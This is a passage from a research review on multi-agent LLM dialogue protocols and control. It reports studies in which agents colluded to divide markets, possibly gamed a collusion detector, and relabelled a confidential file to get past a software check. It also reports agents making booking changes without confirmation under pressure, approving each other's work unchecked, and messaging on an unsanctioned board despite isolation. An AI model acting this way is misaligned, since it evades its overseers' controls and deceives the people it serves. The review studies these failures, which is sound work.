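| Two rounds, every agent sees every answer | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, every agent sees every answer | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, a central agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

These averages exaggerate the advantage of voting. Qwen got 99% of the arithmetic problems right with the vote and only 76% with the two-round debate. Without arithmetic, Qwen averages 73.2% with the vote and 73.4% with the debate, while Llama still does about 2.5 points better with the vote. The safer conclusion is that voting matched debate rather than beat it.

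Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself.

Suppose five agents each give the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong answer a weight of 2, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five first answers will be right. The weights then become 6 and 4, and the chance is still 60%. If four agents happen to be right, it rises to 70%, and if only two are, it falls to 50%. In general,

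E[pₜ | beliefs after round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁,

where pₜ is an agent's chance of being right after round t. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Under this model, debate moves individual groups towards or away from the truth but does not improve the average agent.

A vote improves on the average agent because one or two mistakes can't change the result. In this example, at least three of the five agents will be right 68% of the time. If they vote after one round of debate, we calculate that the majority will be right about 67% of the time. The debate makes the vote slightly worse because all five agents have read the same answers, so an unlucky first round misleads them all.

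Choi and colleagues also tested extra rules to improve the debate. When each agent had a 30% chance of copying the previous round's majority answer, accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 75.8% with Qwen, still below the accuracy of a vote without debate. When the experimenters froze every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, accuracy reached 82.9%. Nobody could use that rule in practice, since it requires knowing the answers, but it shows how much accuracy a group loses when agents abandon correct answers.

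The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore reasons. This assumption fits the benchmarks fairly well, because every agent sees the same question and can work out for itself anything the others could tell it. In a dispute, however, each side usually has its own evidence. If one agent knows that a missing driver would make the dealer liable and the other knows that the driver was missing, neither can reach the answer alone, so voting on their first answers won't produce it.

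A vote between the two parties to a dispute would usually tie, so to use voting the marketplace would need a panel of agents with no stake in the refund. The experiments give some support to having panel members vote independently after they have seen the evidence. They give much less support to stopping the parties from arguing, because the panel may get the evidence from those arguments.

### Who should end the debate

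If discussion mainly adds noise, shorter debates should do better, and in several experiments they did. Both models that Choi and colleagues tested were less accurate after five rounds than after two. Kaesberg and colleagues varied the discussion from one to ten rounds on StrategyQA and found that accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, apart from an unexplained jump at the tenth.

Agents also did better in a variant with less contact, where they could see each other's latest solutions but not discuss them. Their average accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 58.3% to 65.7%, probably because they kept more of their own ideas.

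*When Order Matters* (2026) reports that three agents became more accurate between the first and fourth rounds but improved little after that. This was a pilot with 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, so the best number of rounds may depend on difficulty. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) argues against fixing the number of rounds, because agents often agree in the first round on an easy question and may still disagree after five on a hard one.

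Several researchers have therefore replaced the fixed length with a test after each round. In *Sequential Consensus*, a judge model scores how closely the agents' positions match, and a statistical rule determines whether to continue. *HCP-MAD* (2026) checks whether a pair of agents is deadlocked, either because they keep swapping answers or because they keep disagreeing without changing their answers. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses calibration to identify the answers that remain plausible, and stops when only one is left. Debates reached that point for 98.2% of mathematics questions but only 52.6% of engineering questions, so a system that waited for a single answer would often need another way to decide.

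*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compared a fixed limit of three rounds with two tests that end the discussion based on the agents' answers. The fixed limit had the best average accuracy and used the least text, although the tests helped on some individual tasks.

The best result for flexible stopping comes from *Meta-Moderator* (2026), in which a separate model is trained to decide when to stop the debate and which answer to accept. The debaters ran on Llama 3.1 8B.

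| Benchmark | Moderator picks the answer after a fixed length of three | Moderator also decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 24.1% | 27.7% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 28.0% | 35.8% |
| StrategyQA | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 67.2% |

Letting the moderator decide when to stop raised scores by 5.4 points on average. But an untrained moderator that could decide when to stop did worse on GSM8K, AMC and MMLU than the trained moderator did with a fixed dialogue length.

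In all of these systems, someone other than the debaters decides when to stop, either by setting a limit in advance or by judging the debate as it runs. Comparing the two therefore doesn't test self-regulation. The debaters also want the same answer, whereas a seller's agent that knew about the deadlock test could repeat its position until the system ended a debate that was going badly for it.

Another of Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments comes closer to self-regulation, because it let agents challenge the group's final answer. When the experimenters planted bad answers, agents challenged 99% of the irrelevant ones and 75% of the wrong ones. But when they challenged the group's real answers, their replacements were no better overall. They also challenged fewer answers after reading the discussion history (60% fewer on StrategyQA). Agents that judge for themselves whether an issue needs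 more discussion may therefore be too easily satisfied by a discussion they have just read.

### A coordinator or a group of equals

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied jobs that require using tools over many steps, which are more complex than answering a question. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5. In centralised groups, a coordinating agent divided the work, checked the results and combined them. In decentralised groups, all the agents could talk to each other and tried to reach a consensus over several rounds. Single agents and groups had the same tools and matched computing budgets.

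| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with a centralised group | Change with a decentralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so +80.8% in the first row means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a sixth task, which used the command line, centralised groups did 19.2% worse than a single agent.

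The task mattered much more than who was in charge. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, and the groups used up their budget on messages about jobs that a single agent could finish in three turns. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents start to make results worse once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. A dispute has elements of both tasks, since agents can divide up the search for delivery records but each reply in the argument depends on the last.

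Kim and colleagues argue that a coordinator stops errors from spreading. They estimate that errors multiplied by a factor of 4.4 in centralised groups, 7.8 in decentralised ones and 17.2 in groups whose members never communicated. However, these factors measure extra work recorded in the run logs. The groups failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent, and the error factor did not significantly predict performance after controlling for other features of the groups. The case for a central checker is therefore weaker than the error factors suggest.

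The comparison is again indirect, because the experimenters assigned both structures and even a decentralised group had to follow the rounds they set. A direct test would let some groups decide whether to appoint a coordinator. The case for giving them that choice is slightly weaker because a designer who knows the type of task can often choose well in advance. A statistical model built from the experiments correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the configurations not used to build it.

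### Arguing for what one is owed

The agents in these experiments shared a goal, as did those in the ProtocolBench comparison of message standards. *Dialogue games that agents play within a society* (Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues, 2009) simulated agents with separate interests. Each of the 30 programmed agents had 20 to 30 jobs, worth about £1,000 on average, and the agents had to negotiate for one another's help. Each agent's roles gave it obligations to some of the others, and an agent that refused to meet an obligation owed a penalty.

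The agents did not know all the rules, so one might not pay a penalty because it did not realise it owed one. The dealer's agent, for example, might not know the marketplace's refund rule. Under one strategy, the agent that expected a penalty accepted whatever it received. Under another, it argued with the other agent. The two exchanged their reasons, found the mistake or gap in their knowledge, and corrected it.

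Arguing raised the group's total earnings at most levels of missing knowledge. It also reduced the number of messages. When the agents lacked half of the information about their obligations, groups that never argued sent 335,424 negotiation messages on average, while groups that argued sent 294,322. The arguments themselves added only about 0.2% to the message count. They saved messages because an agent that had learned about an obligation could use that knowledge in later negotiations. In one setting, agents began with 60% of this information and ended with about 90%.

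The benefit of arguing disappeared when agents had perfect knowledge, because there was nothing to argue about, and when they had none, because nobody noticed that a penalty was missing. It also shrank when agents had many roles, because an agent that didn't know about one obligation could usually rely on another. Arguing still helped when 80% of the arguments failed to settle the point.

Agents that asked for a reason after the first refusal earned about as much as those that waited until the last refusal, but needed fewer messages. An agent that learns the other lacks the skill for a job can stop making offers and look elsewhere. In the chair example, this favours a protocol that lets the buyer's agent challenge a refusal immediately. The five-locution protocol does not allow this, because a refusal ends the dialogue.

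Karunatillake and colleagues then let agents hide information when revealing it would add more to their obligations than to their rights. Total earnings fell slightly and the number of messages rose. The experiment measured the whole group's earnings when all the agents could hide information, so it doesn't show whether a single secretive agent would profit among open ones. It might well, since an agent can win some formal dialogues by leaving out a fact. If so, every agent would have a reason to hide information even if they would all earn more by sharing it.

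These results probably overstate the benefits of arguing, because the agents never lied and had a built-in check of whether a disputed premise was true. The dealer and the office have no such check for their two call logs. The study also compares strategies within one designed protocol, so it is better evidence on whether agents should be allowed to argue than on who should write the rules.

### When agents set the terms themselves

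One experiment by Karunatillake and colleagues comes closer to comparing fixed and free rules. Agents could bargain over the penalties attached to their obligations, accepting a lower penalty on one in return for a higher penalty on another. For example, the office might give up its penalty for late invoices if the dealer agreed to a larger one for late armrests. They report that such trades improved the group's performance. The agents changed only what they owed each other, and the protocol for their conversations stayed fixed. Still, the result suggests that a rule-writer can do better by leaving some terms open, because the agents know which rights they need.

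Lee's bargaining experiment compares fixed and free procedures more directly for agents with opposing interests, though it varied only the form of their messages. Models that could negotiate their own notation made slightly more deals than those that had to use English, but both groups missed most of the available deals, so choosing their own notation did little for their principals.

Rehm's fishing experiment is the closest test of how the choice of procedure affects a group's welfare. When fish were plentiful, groups that could make their own laws avoided starvation more often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. When fish were scarce, laws hardly helped, because the catch was too small to meet all five agents' needs however it was divided.

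That experiment also leaves open how to count an agent that the others vote to expel. Expulsion can save the remaining four, so it would count as a success if only the survivors were measured, even though the expelled agent has lost everything it was trying to protect.

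## How far can the course and outcome of a dialogue be predicted?

Before the office manager lets her agent send the refund request, she might want to know what the dealer's agent can reply, whether the exchange will end, how long it will take and who will end up with the €200. A protocol fixed in advance lets her answer some of these questions much better than others. The answers also depend on the agents following the protocol, which language models don't always do.

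### What the rules settle and what they leave open

A designer can write the five-locution protocol as a finite-state machine, which lists the states a dialogue can be in and the messages that lead from one state to the next. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, defines a protocol of this kind as

P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ).

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the initial state and F the set of final states. For each state and action, δ gives the possible next states, and an action is permitted in a state only if δ gives at least one next state. The permitted next moves are therefore the easiest to predict. Anyone with the transcript can list the legal replies to a request, but cannot tell from it which one the seller's agent will choose.

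Whether the dialogue will end is harder to predict. Sikaroudi's library for building agents rejects any protocol with a state that can't lead to a final one. The protocol for the chairs passes this check because the seller's agent can accept or refuse after any justification. But it also allows the endless loop of challenge and justify, so the check shows only that the dialogue can end. To guarantee that it will, a designer has to ban repetition, as Parsons and colleagues did, or limit the number of challenges.

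A limit on the number of challenges also limits a dialogue's length. A dialogue with k challenges has 2 + 2k messages, so with a limit of three challenges it must have two, four, six or eight messages.

Each of those four dialogues can end in acceptance or refusal, depending on the seller's strategy. If an observer knew that the dealer's agent challenges any request over €50 and then refuses it, they could predict the entire dialogue: request, challenge, justify, refuse. Some protocols have rules that do more to determine the winner, such as the repetition rule in the game with two call logs, but the observer still has to know which arguments each side has and which it will use.

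No public rule settles any of the four under self-regulation. Vreeswijk's discussions all ended, but he could not estimate the length of their records from the input.

Language models also make strategy harder to know. The dealer could once have read its agent's strategy in the code, but it may not know whether an agent built on a language model will refuse. *Contemporary Agent Technology* contrasts older knowledge-based systems, whose developers can trace each step of the reasoning, with language models, whose knowledge is implicit in billions of numerical weights and whose output is partly random.

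### A maths tutor with four sets of instructions

A language-model agent often receives its protocol as part of a prompt, but the prompt cannot block an illegal move. *FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025) proposes a way to write a protocol into a prompt and measure how well a model follows it. The designer specifies seven elements, whose initials form the name: final states, agents, states, triggers, roles, initial state and constraints.

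Jin's example is a maths tutor for a kindergarten child. The tutor first asks the child to choose between easy and hard problems. It then asks one question, evaluates the answer and asks whether the child wants "MORE" at the same level or a "CHANGE" of level. There is no final state, so the lesson can continue indefinitely.

Jin wrote these instructions at four levels of formality. Level 1 is a short description. Level 2 adds the exact wording of the feedback and explains what the two commands do. Level 3 has separate steps for easy and hard problems, and level 4 adds instructions to wait, exact wording for the tutor's question about what to do next, and a list of critical rules.

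Three models then acted as the tutor in a scripted conversation of 21 turns, with 20 runs for each model at each level. The score is the number of correct turns before the first violation, divided by 21. A tutor whose first violation is on turn 11 scores 10/21, or 0.48.

| Formality | DeepSeek-V3.2 | ChatGPT-5 | Phi4-14.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.67 (0.16) | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.59 (0.16) |
| Level 2 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.32 (0.27) |
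| Level 3 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.16) | 0.52 (0.28) |
| Level 4 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.39 (0.26) | 0.75 (0.36) |

(Mean score, with the standard deviation in brackets.)

DeepSeek followed the protocol perfectly in all 60 runs at levels 2 to 4. ChatGPT-5 did best at level 3 and worst at level 4, where some runs were perfect and others failed early. Phi4, a much smaller model, varied so much that Jin found no reliable best level for it.

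Jin concludes that the best level of formality depends on a model's capacity. The experiment offers limited support for this, because ChatGPT-5, which Jin estimates to be the largest of the three models, did worse than DeepSeek at every level. ChatGPT-5 was also the only model that used a reasoning mode. A safer conclusion is that designers should test a prompt on the model that will use it.

Some of the violations are arguably the designer's fault. At level 4, ChatGPT-5 sometimes rejected the child's "more" because the instructions say "MORE". Only level 4 tells the tutor to treat anything except the two commands as invalid, so the model was applying a written rule more literally than Jin intended. At the lower levels, the models had to guess some of the rules. For example, the scripted child answers "yes" and "what" when asked to choose. The tutor should then repeat the options, but only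 level 4 mentions this.

The child's scripted turns always count as correct, which raises the score, but counting stops at the tutor's first mistake, even if the tutor follows every later rule. ChatGPT-5's score of 0.39 therefore doesn't mean that 39% of its moves were legal.

Rules about message format can also cause problems. *MASLab* (2025) analyses an extreme case in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to name a set number of agents in a set format. Format errors accounted for 53% of the system's failures on the MMLU-Pro exam questions and 57% of those on a mathematics benchmark.

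### When the customer pushes back

Jin's scripted child never argues with the tutor, but Sikaroudi tested a rule in conversations with simulated customers who do argue. The test used the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The rule required an agent to list the details of a booking change and get an explicit "yes" before making it.

With cooperative customers, an agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 obeyed this rule in all 50 tasks. Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to push back when the agent first asked for confirmation. They were to say that they had already explained what they wanted and that it should just do it, and to say yes only if it asked again. Under this pressure, the Haiku agent made changes without a yes in 29 of 128 runs (23%), and an agent running on the older GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50 (26%). The test with cooperative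 customers was therefore a poor guide to how reliably the Haiku agent would follow the same rule under pressure.

In another condition, software showed the model only the tools permitted in the current state. The tools for changing a booking appeared only when the customer's latest message contained a yes. These agents made no unconfirmed changes, but no other result was possible because the software and the test used the same definition of a yes. The restriction did not significantly affect how many tasks the agents completed. The Haiku agent passed 105 of 128 runs with it and 112 without it, while the GPT-4.1 agent passed 22 of 50 with it and 20 without it. With the restriction, an observer can be sure that the agent's next action will be one the software permits, although the software would also accept "yes, but not that one" as confirmation.

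The outcome of a dialogue can be easier to predict than its course. In the first run under pressure, the Haiku agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and τ-bench still gave it full marks for eight of them because the booking ended up as expected. The office manager might not mind a missing confirmation if she received the right refund, but she would mind if the dealer claimed that her agent had agreed to five per cent "in full settlement".

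### Agents that miss the end

A final state ends a dialogue only if the agents recognise it or the software enforces it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in 1,642 runs of systems in which several language-model agents worked together. Nearly a fifth of the failures concerned when to stop, with 12.4% from agents that were unaware of the stopping condition and 6.2% from agents that stopped too early. Agents that departed from their assigned roles accounted for only 1.5%.

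These are shares of failures, not of runs, so the office manager can't use them to estimate how likely her agent is to keep arguing after a refusal. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The low figure for roles is encouraging, but these agents were working together, and nobody was trying to talk them out of their roles.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that have separate principals and private information, and compares these types with those of Cemri and colleagues. Some are new, such as a useful capability that the other agents never discover. Others change their meaning, because the same act can be loyal to one principal and a failure for another. For example, the dealer may be pleased if its agent withholds a call log that would help the office. Failure rates from cooperative systems are therefore a poor guide to disputes.

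It may still be possible to predict the kind of failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims that this "appears feasible" from a system's specification alone. Its examples come from agents that estimated probabilities. A group whose members criticised each other lost a correct minority view, agents working in sequence became confident without checking the earlier evidence, and a group seeking consensus settled near the midpoint. These failures are consistent with how the agents were organised, but there are only three cases, and the last doesn't fit neatly into one of the types Cemri and colleagues defined.

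Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*. They argue that agents' collective behaviour becomes harder to predict as they depend more on each other, because one agent's error can spread through later rounds and become hard to trace. The two views are compatible, since a designer might know that a group is prone to false consensus without knowing which dispute it will get wrong.

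### Conventions that nobody wrote

Agents can also develop rules without anyone writing or agreeing on them. On a marketplace, for example, they might come to treat three days of silence as acceptance. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses the naming game to study how such conventions form.

In each round of the game, two randomly chosen agents pick a name from a list without seeing each other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. The agents remember their last five rounds, and their instructions mention only one other player, not a population. The main experiment had 24 agents and ten names, each a single letter.

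With three of the four models, the whole population settled on one name by about the fifteenth round. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The winning name varied from run to run, but some names won much more often than others.

Testing a single agent sometimes, but not always, predicts which letter a population will settle on. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, each strongly preferred A, and the population always settled on A. In a game with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, yet the populations favoured M.

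The bias came from how agents reacted to their experience. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Each successful match then made the agents more likely to repeat the name they had used, so a small asymmetry could determine which name the whole population adopted.

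Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other name, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama 2. It was larger when the established name had been more likely to win from the start. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the less likely name without any such agents. In earlier experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

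These models are now old. The names were equally good for everyone, but a convention that silence means acceptance would favour either dealers or buyers, depending on who had made the last offer. The agents that stood to lose might resist it, so the thresholds may not apply to disputes.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents organised themselves. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was the best move. The agents may therefore have been reproducing material about such games from their training data. They also object that the simulation reduces an agent's list to the last name that matched, which makes repetition trivial.

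*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) points out that the models, when questioned, answered as if they were playing against one opponent. If every agent had stuck to the name that worked with its first partner, different pairs would have kept different names and the population would not have agreed on one. Knowledge of the game also doesn't explain why a minority could overturn a convention that everyone already followed.

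The reply is convincing about the minorities and the collective bias, but it doesn't rule out some influence from training. That possibility matters for prediction mainly in new situations. If agents converge because they recognise a textbook game, they might behave less predictably in a dispute unlike any in the textbooks.

### Predicting the average dialogue

A defender of self-regulation can reply that single runs may be unpredictable while the process as a whole is quite regular. Suppose the seller's agent answers each request or justification with a challenge with probability c, and otherwise accepts or refuses. With no limit on challenges, the average length is

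2 + 2c / (1 − c)

messages. If c is 0.5, the average dialogue has four messages, and about 6% have ten or more. No rule guarantees that any of these dialogues will end, but a marketplace that handles thousands of them could still plan its computing capacity.

The naming game supports this reply. One could predict fairly well that a population would agree, roughly when, and which of the ten letters were most likely to win, but nobody could be certain which letter would win a given run. Predicting how an external protocol will go often takes the same kind of statistics once language models run it. Jin's scores are also averages, and ChatGPT-5's average at level 4 does little to predict what it will do in the next lesson.

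Such predictions require many runs under the same conditions. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran most of their ten-name games 40 times. If a name won half of 40 games, the margin of error on its chance of winning would be about 15 percentage points either way. The estimate would also apply only to that model and that list of names, because the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention differed so much between models. It would be more useful to the marketplace than to the office, which has only one dispute to settle, about forty chairs.

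The more serious problem is that an opponent can change the conditions on purpose. One change in how Sikaroudi's customers behaved raised the share of runs with a violation from zero to 23%. A dealer that learned that marketplaces plan for an average of four messages could set its agent to challenge every time. Then c would be 1, and the formula would no longer give an average because the dialogue would never end. A limit of three challenges, enforced by the marketplace's software, would still stop that agent after eight messages.

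## Who can monitor, stop or redirect the agents?

A limit of three challenges lets the marketplace end the chair dispute, but it doesn't help an office manager who wants to end it sooner. It also takes a decision away from the two agents. Vreeswijk's agents control how their own disputes proceed, but a marketplace or a principal usually wants that control. People can therefore agree that "control" matters but disagree about who should have it.

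### More control for the agents, less for the office

Suppose the office manager tells her agent to recover the €200 and lets it run the dispute as it likes. It asks the haulier's agent why the lorry was late, and the haulier's agent brings in its insurer's agent. To save money, the four agents agree on a compressed notation. An hour later, the office manager opens the log, finds two hundred messages she can't read, and tells her agent to stop. Her agent stops, but the other three continue and still have the call log it shared.

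Her agent's choices of whom to ask and how to write may each have been a sensible way to pursue the refund. But the first moved the dispute to agents she can't stop, and the second left her unable to follow it. Under the five-locution protocol with a limit of three challenges, she would have had at most eight labelled messages to read, but she might never have learned why the lorry was late.

The office manager could avoid much of this loss by restricting what her agent may do instead of how it argues. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) likewise recommends that people set the objectives and acceptable risks and let agents decide how to pursue those objectives. For example, she could forbid her agent to share the call log, cap its spending at €20 and require her approval for any settlement.

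These restrictions bind only her own agent. Kampik and colleagues point out that nobody can have central control over agents on the web, where a task may cross several organisations and jurisdictions. In their example, a patient registered with a clinic in one country wants a vaccination in another. Each country's health service has its own policies and record formats, and neither can redirect the other's agents.

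### Limits, logs and a way to reach a person

A shared external protocol can give one party some control over all the agents. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes the usual ways to exercise that control. The chapter is engineering guidance, not an experiment, and mostly concerns agents that work for one organisation. The last column below lists what would remain if the agents in a dispute set their own rules.

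| Means of control | Under an external protocol | If agents set their own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on rounds | Software ends the dialogue after a fixed number | Weak, because agents can start a new dialogue |
| Limit on time or cost | Software ends the dialogue when the budget runs out | Survives for each principal's own agent |
| Message types | Every message has a label, such as proposal, critique or decision | Survives only while the agents use the labels |
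| Log | Software records each message, with the model version and policy in force | Survives on monitored channels, but may be unreadable |
| Reason for stopping | Software records a code, such as "consensus reached" or "budget exceeded" | Reliable for an outside cut-off, otherwise the agents' own account |
| Arbiter | A named referee decides by a fixed rule | Survives if the principals agreed to it beforehand |
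| Escalation to a person | Software refers a deadlock to someone | Survives if no settlement counts without a person's approval |

The controls that hold up best depend on something the agents can't supply themselves, such as money or a signature. The office manager can stop paying for the model without understanding the notation it reads. But a spending limit could cut off her agent one message before the dealer's agent gives in. Nowaczyk admits that choosing the right limits isn't always straightforward.

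A recorded reason for stopping helps her decide what to do next. If the reason is "budget exceeded", the claim may still be good, and she could pay for another hour. If it is "consensus reached", she should check what her agent accepted.

Logs are of limited use if nobody can interpret them, as Vreeswijk found with his own agents. Separating arguing from acting may be more effective. Nowaczyk suggests letting only one agent use tools that have real effects, and only after another agent has approved the step. The office could let one agent argue freely and give a separate program the power to accept money or give up a claim, which would make a bad argument much less likely to lead to a bad settlement.

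All of this assumes that the agents stay within the structure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. Törnberg cites the incident as an example of informal practices departing from a formal arrangement, because the agents developed conventions and a division of labour that nobody had intended.

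The isolation was an external rule, but it gave the people in charge much less control than they might have assumed. A designer who imposes a structure also has to check that agents follow it, and a log of the approved channel doesn't record what they write elsewhere. METR investigated one incident and didn't compare protocols, so its findings don't show whether agents with more freedom would have been easier or harder to control.

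### Written principles and enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how much control a market operator gains by enforcing its rules. Two firms sold the same two products in a simulated market. In each round, a language-model agent for each firm decided how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as total output rose. The agents could see past quantities, prices and profits but couldn't write to each other.

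Without any discussion, such agents can divide a market between them, as if one furniture dealer stopped selling desks and its rival stopped selling chairs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looked for this in two ways. To measure concentration, they added the squares of the two firms' market shares in a product:

HHI = s₁² + s₂².

The result is 0.5 if the two firms share the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. If one makes 80 units and the other 5, it is about 0.89. The measure of specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their mean, which is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both products.

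Some specialisation is normal when firms have different costs, so the researchers compared both measures with their values in the competitive equilibrium, where neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. They then placed each run in a tier from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). For example, a run was in tier 4 if concentration was more than 80% above its equilibrium value.

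They compared three regimes:

- Ungoverned agents received an instruction to maximise profit and no rules about collusion.
- Agents with written principles also received a notice that prohibited collusion and market division and warned that someone might be monitoring them.
- Agents under enforced rules faced warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension from the market. One program looked for signs of collusion in the public results and another applied the penalties. Firms could return to good standing by changing their behaviour.

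The penalties follow the same arithmetic as the dealer's fine for an unpaid refund. Collusion stops being worthwhile for a calculating agent if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance of a penalty, S is the expected loss from it and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the other two. Each of the six combinations played 15 times under each regime.

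| Result (90 runs per regime) | Ungoverned | Written principles | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

All six combinations colluded less under enforced rules than under either alternative. The written principles made little difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with them (3.60) than without them (2.93).

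The threat of enforcement was rarely enough on its own. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Even so, about half the runs stayed in tier 2 or above. The operator could monitor the firms, redirect them with fines and stop them with suspensions, but the firms' principals gained no control and lost some profit.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the penalties. In every round, the agents under enforced rules also received a report on both firms' status and advice to diversify across products. The researchers also used two of the four warning signs to score collusion, so agents may have learned to pass the test without competing harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention this risk. They also chose the penalties after piloting several versions, whereas the written notice was a single fixed text.

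*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes this experiment and similar ones as heavily restricted, often to two agents with a fixed interaction protocol. Even the "ungoverned" agents could only submit quantities in rounds designed by someone else, and could not propose a rule or decide when to stop. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of external rule with having no rule about collusion, and does not test self-regulation.

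### Do other experiments agree?

The closest study to a replication supports the main result. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds and scored the final prices from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). The average score was 0.57 when the prompt told the agents to explore different pricing strategies but avoid anything that would undermine profitability. It fell to 0.24 when the prompt also warned that someone was monitoring the market, and to 0.08 when a regulator deducted money for persistent overpricing.

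Garra didn't tell the agents about the deductions, and their written plans show no clear sign that they noticed a regulator. This makes it more plausible that money can change agents' behaviour without notices or advice. But the ranking of warnings and penalties is tentative, because Garra ran each prompt only seven times per treatment and the reported significance tests compare prompts, not treatments.

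Prices fell furthest when Garra added a third seller that picked random prices around the competitive level. A market operator may therefore be able to redirect agents by changing who takes part, without new rules or penalties. This would be harder to apply to the chairs, since the office can't bring in another dealer to owe it the refund.

Written rules worked much better in a different kind of task. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave an agent a confidential file and a choice of specialists. A specialist in the agent's own firm could do the job. One at another firm offered a better result, but could receive the file only with approval or, in some cases, after authorised removal of the sensitive parts.

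| Arrangement | Runs in which the agent broke the rule (of 384) |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Brief written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 |
| Software that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Software that checks the original permission and any later approval | 0 |

The detailed rule did as well as the best software, and better than software that checked the wrong thing. In all 22 cases where the weaker software check failed, the agent had converted or relabelled the file so that it looked safe to send. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for most of these cases.

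Two arrangements had no violations. Agents with the detailed rule never tried to send the file illegally. The better software stopped illegal attempts in 51 runs, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the job legally. The software's advantage for a principal is that it still works when the agent ignores its instructions.

These results may differ from those of *Institutional AI* because the agent lost less by obeying and the rule was clearer. It could get approval and earn 9 points rather than 10, and it could easily tell whether the file had gone to the other firm. In the market, dividing the products was profitable round after round, and an agent had to judge whether its own specialisation counted as collusion. "Never accept less than ten per cent without asking me" is more like the file rule, while "bargain fairly" is more like the notice about collusion. But even a clear instruction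 can fail under pressure, as one did when Sikaroudi's simulated customers pushed back against a request for confirmation.

The file experiment also involved very little interaction. A single planning agent made all the decisions, so it never had to resist another agent's arguments.

### When the rule-writer is the problem

Enforcing a rule gives its writer power over the agents, but it also enforces the writer's mistakes. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested pairs of agents in which each agent checked some code, and its partner could approve the work only after reading the complete log. The logs were 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and messages were limited to 200, so the agents could never meet this condition. The rule required them to reject everything, even though they earned 10 points for judging the work correctly. Many pairs began approving each other's work without the log.

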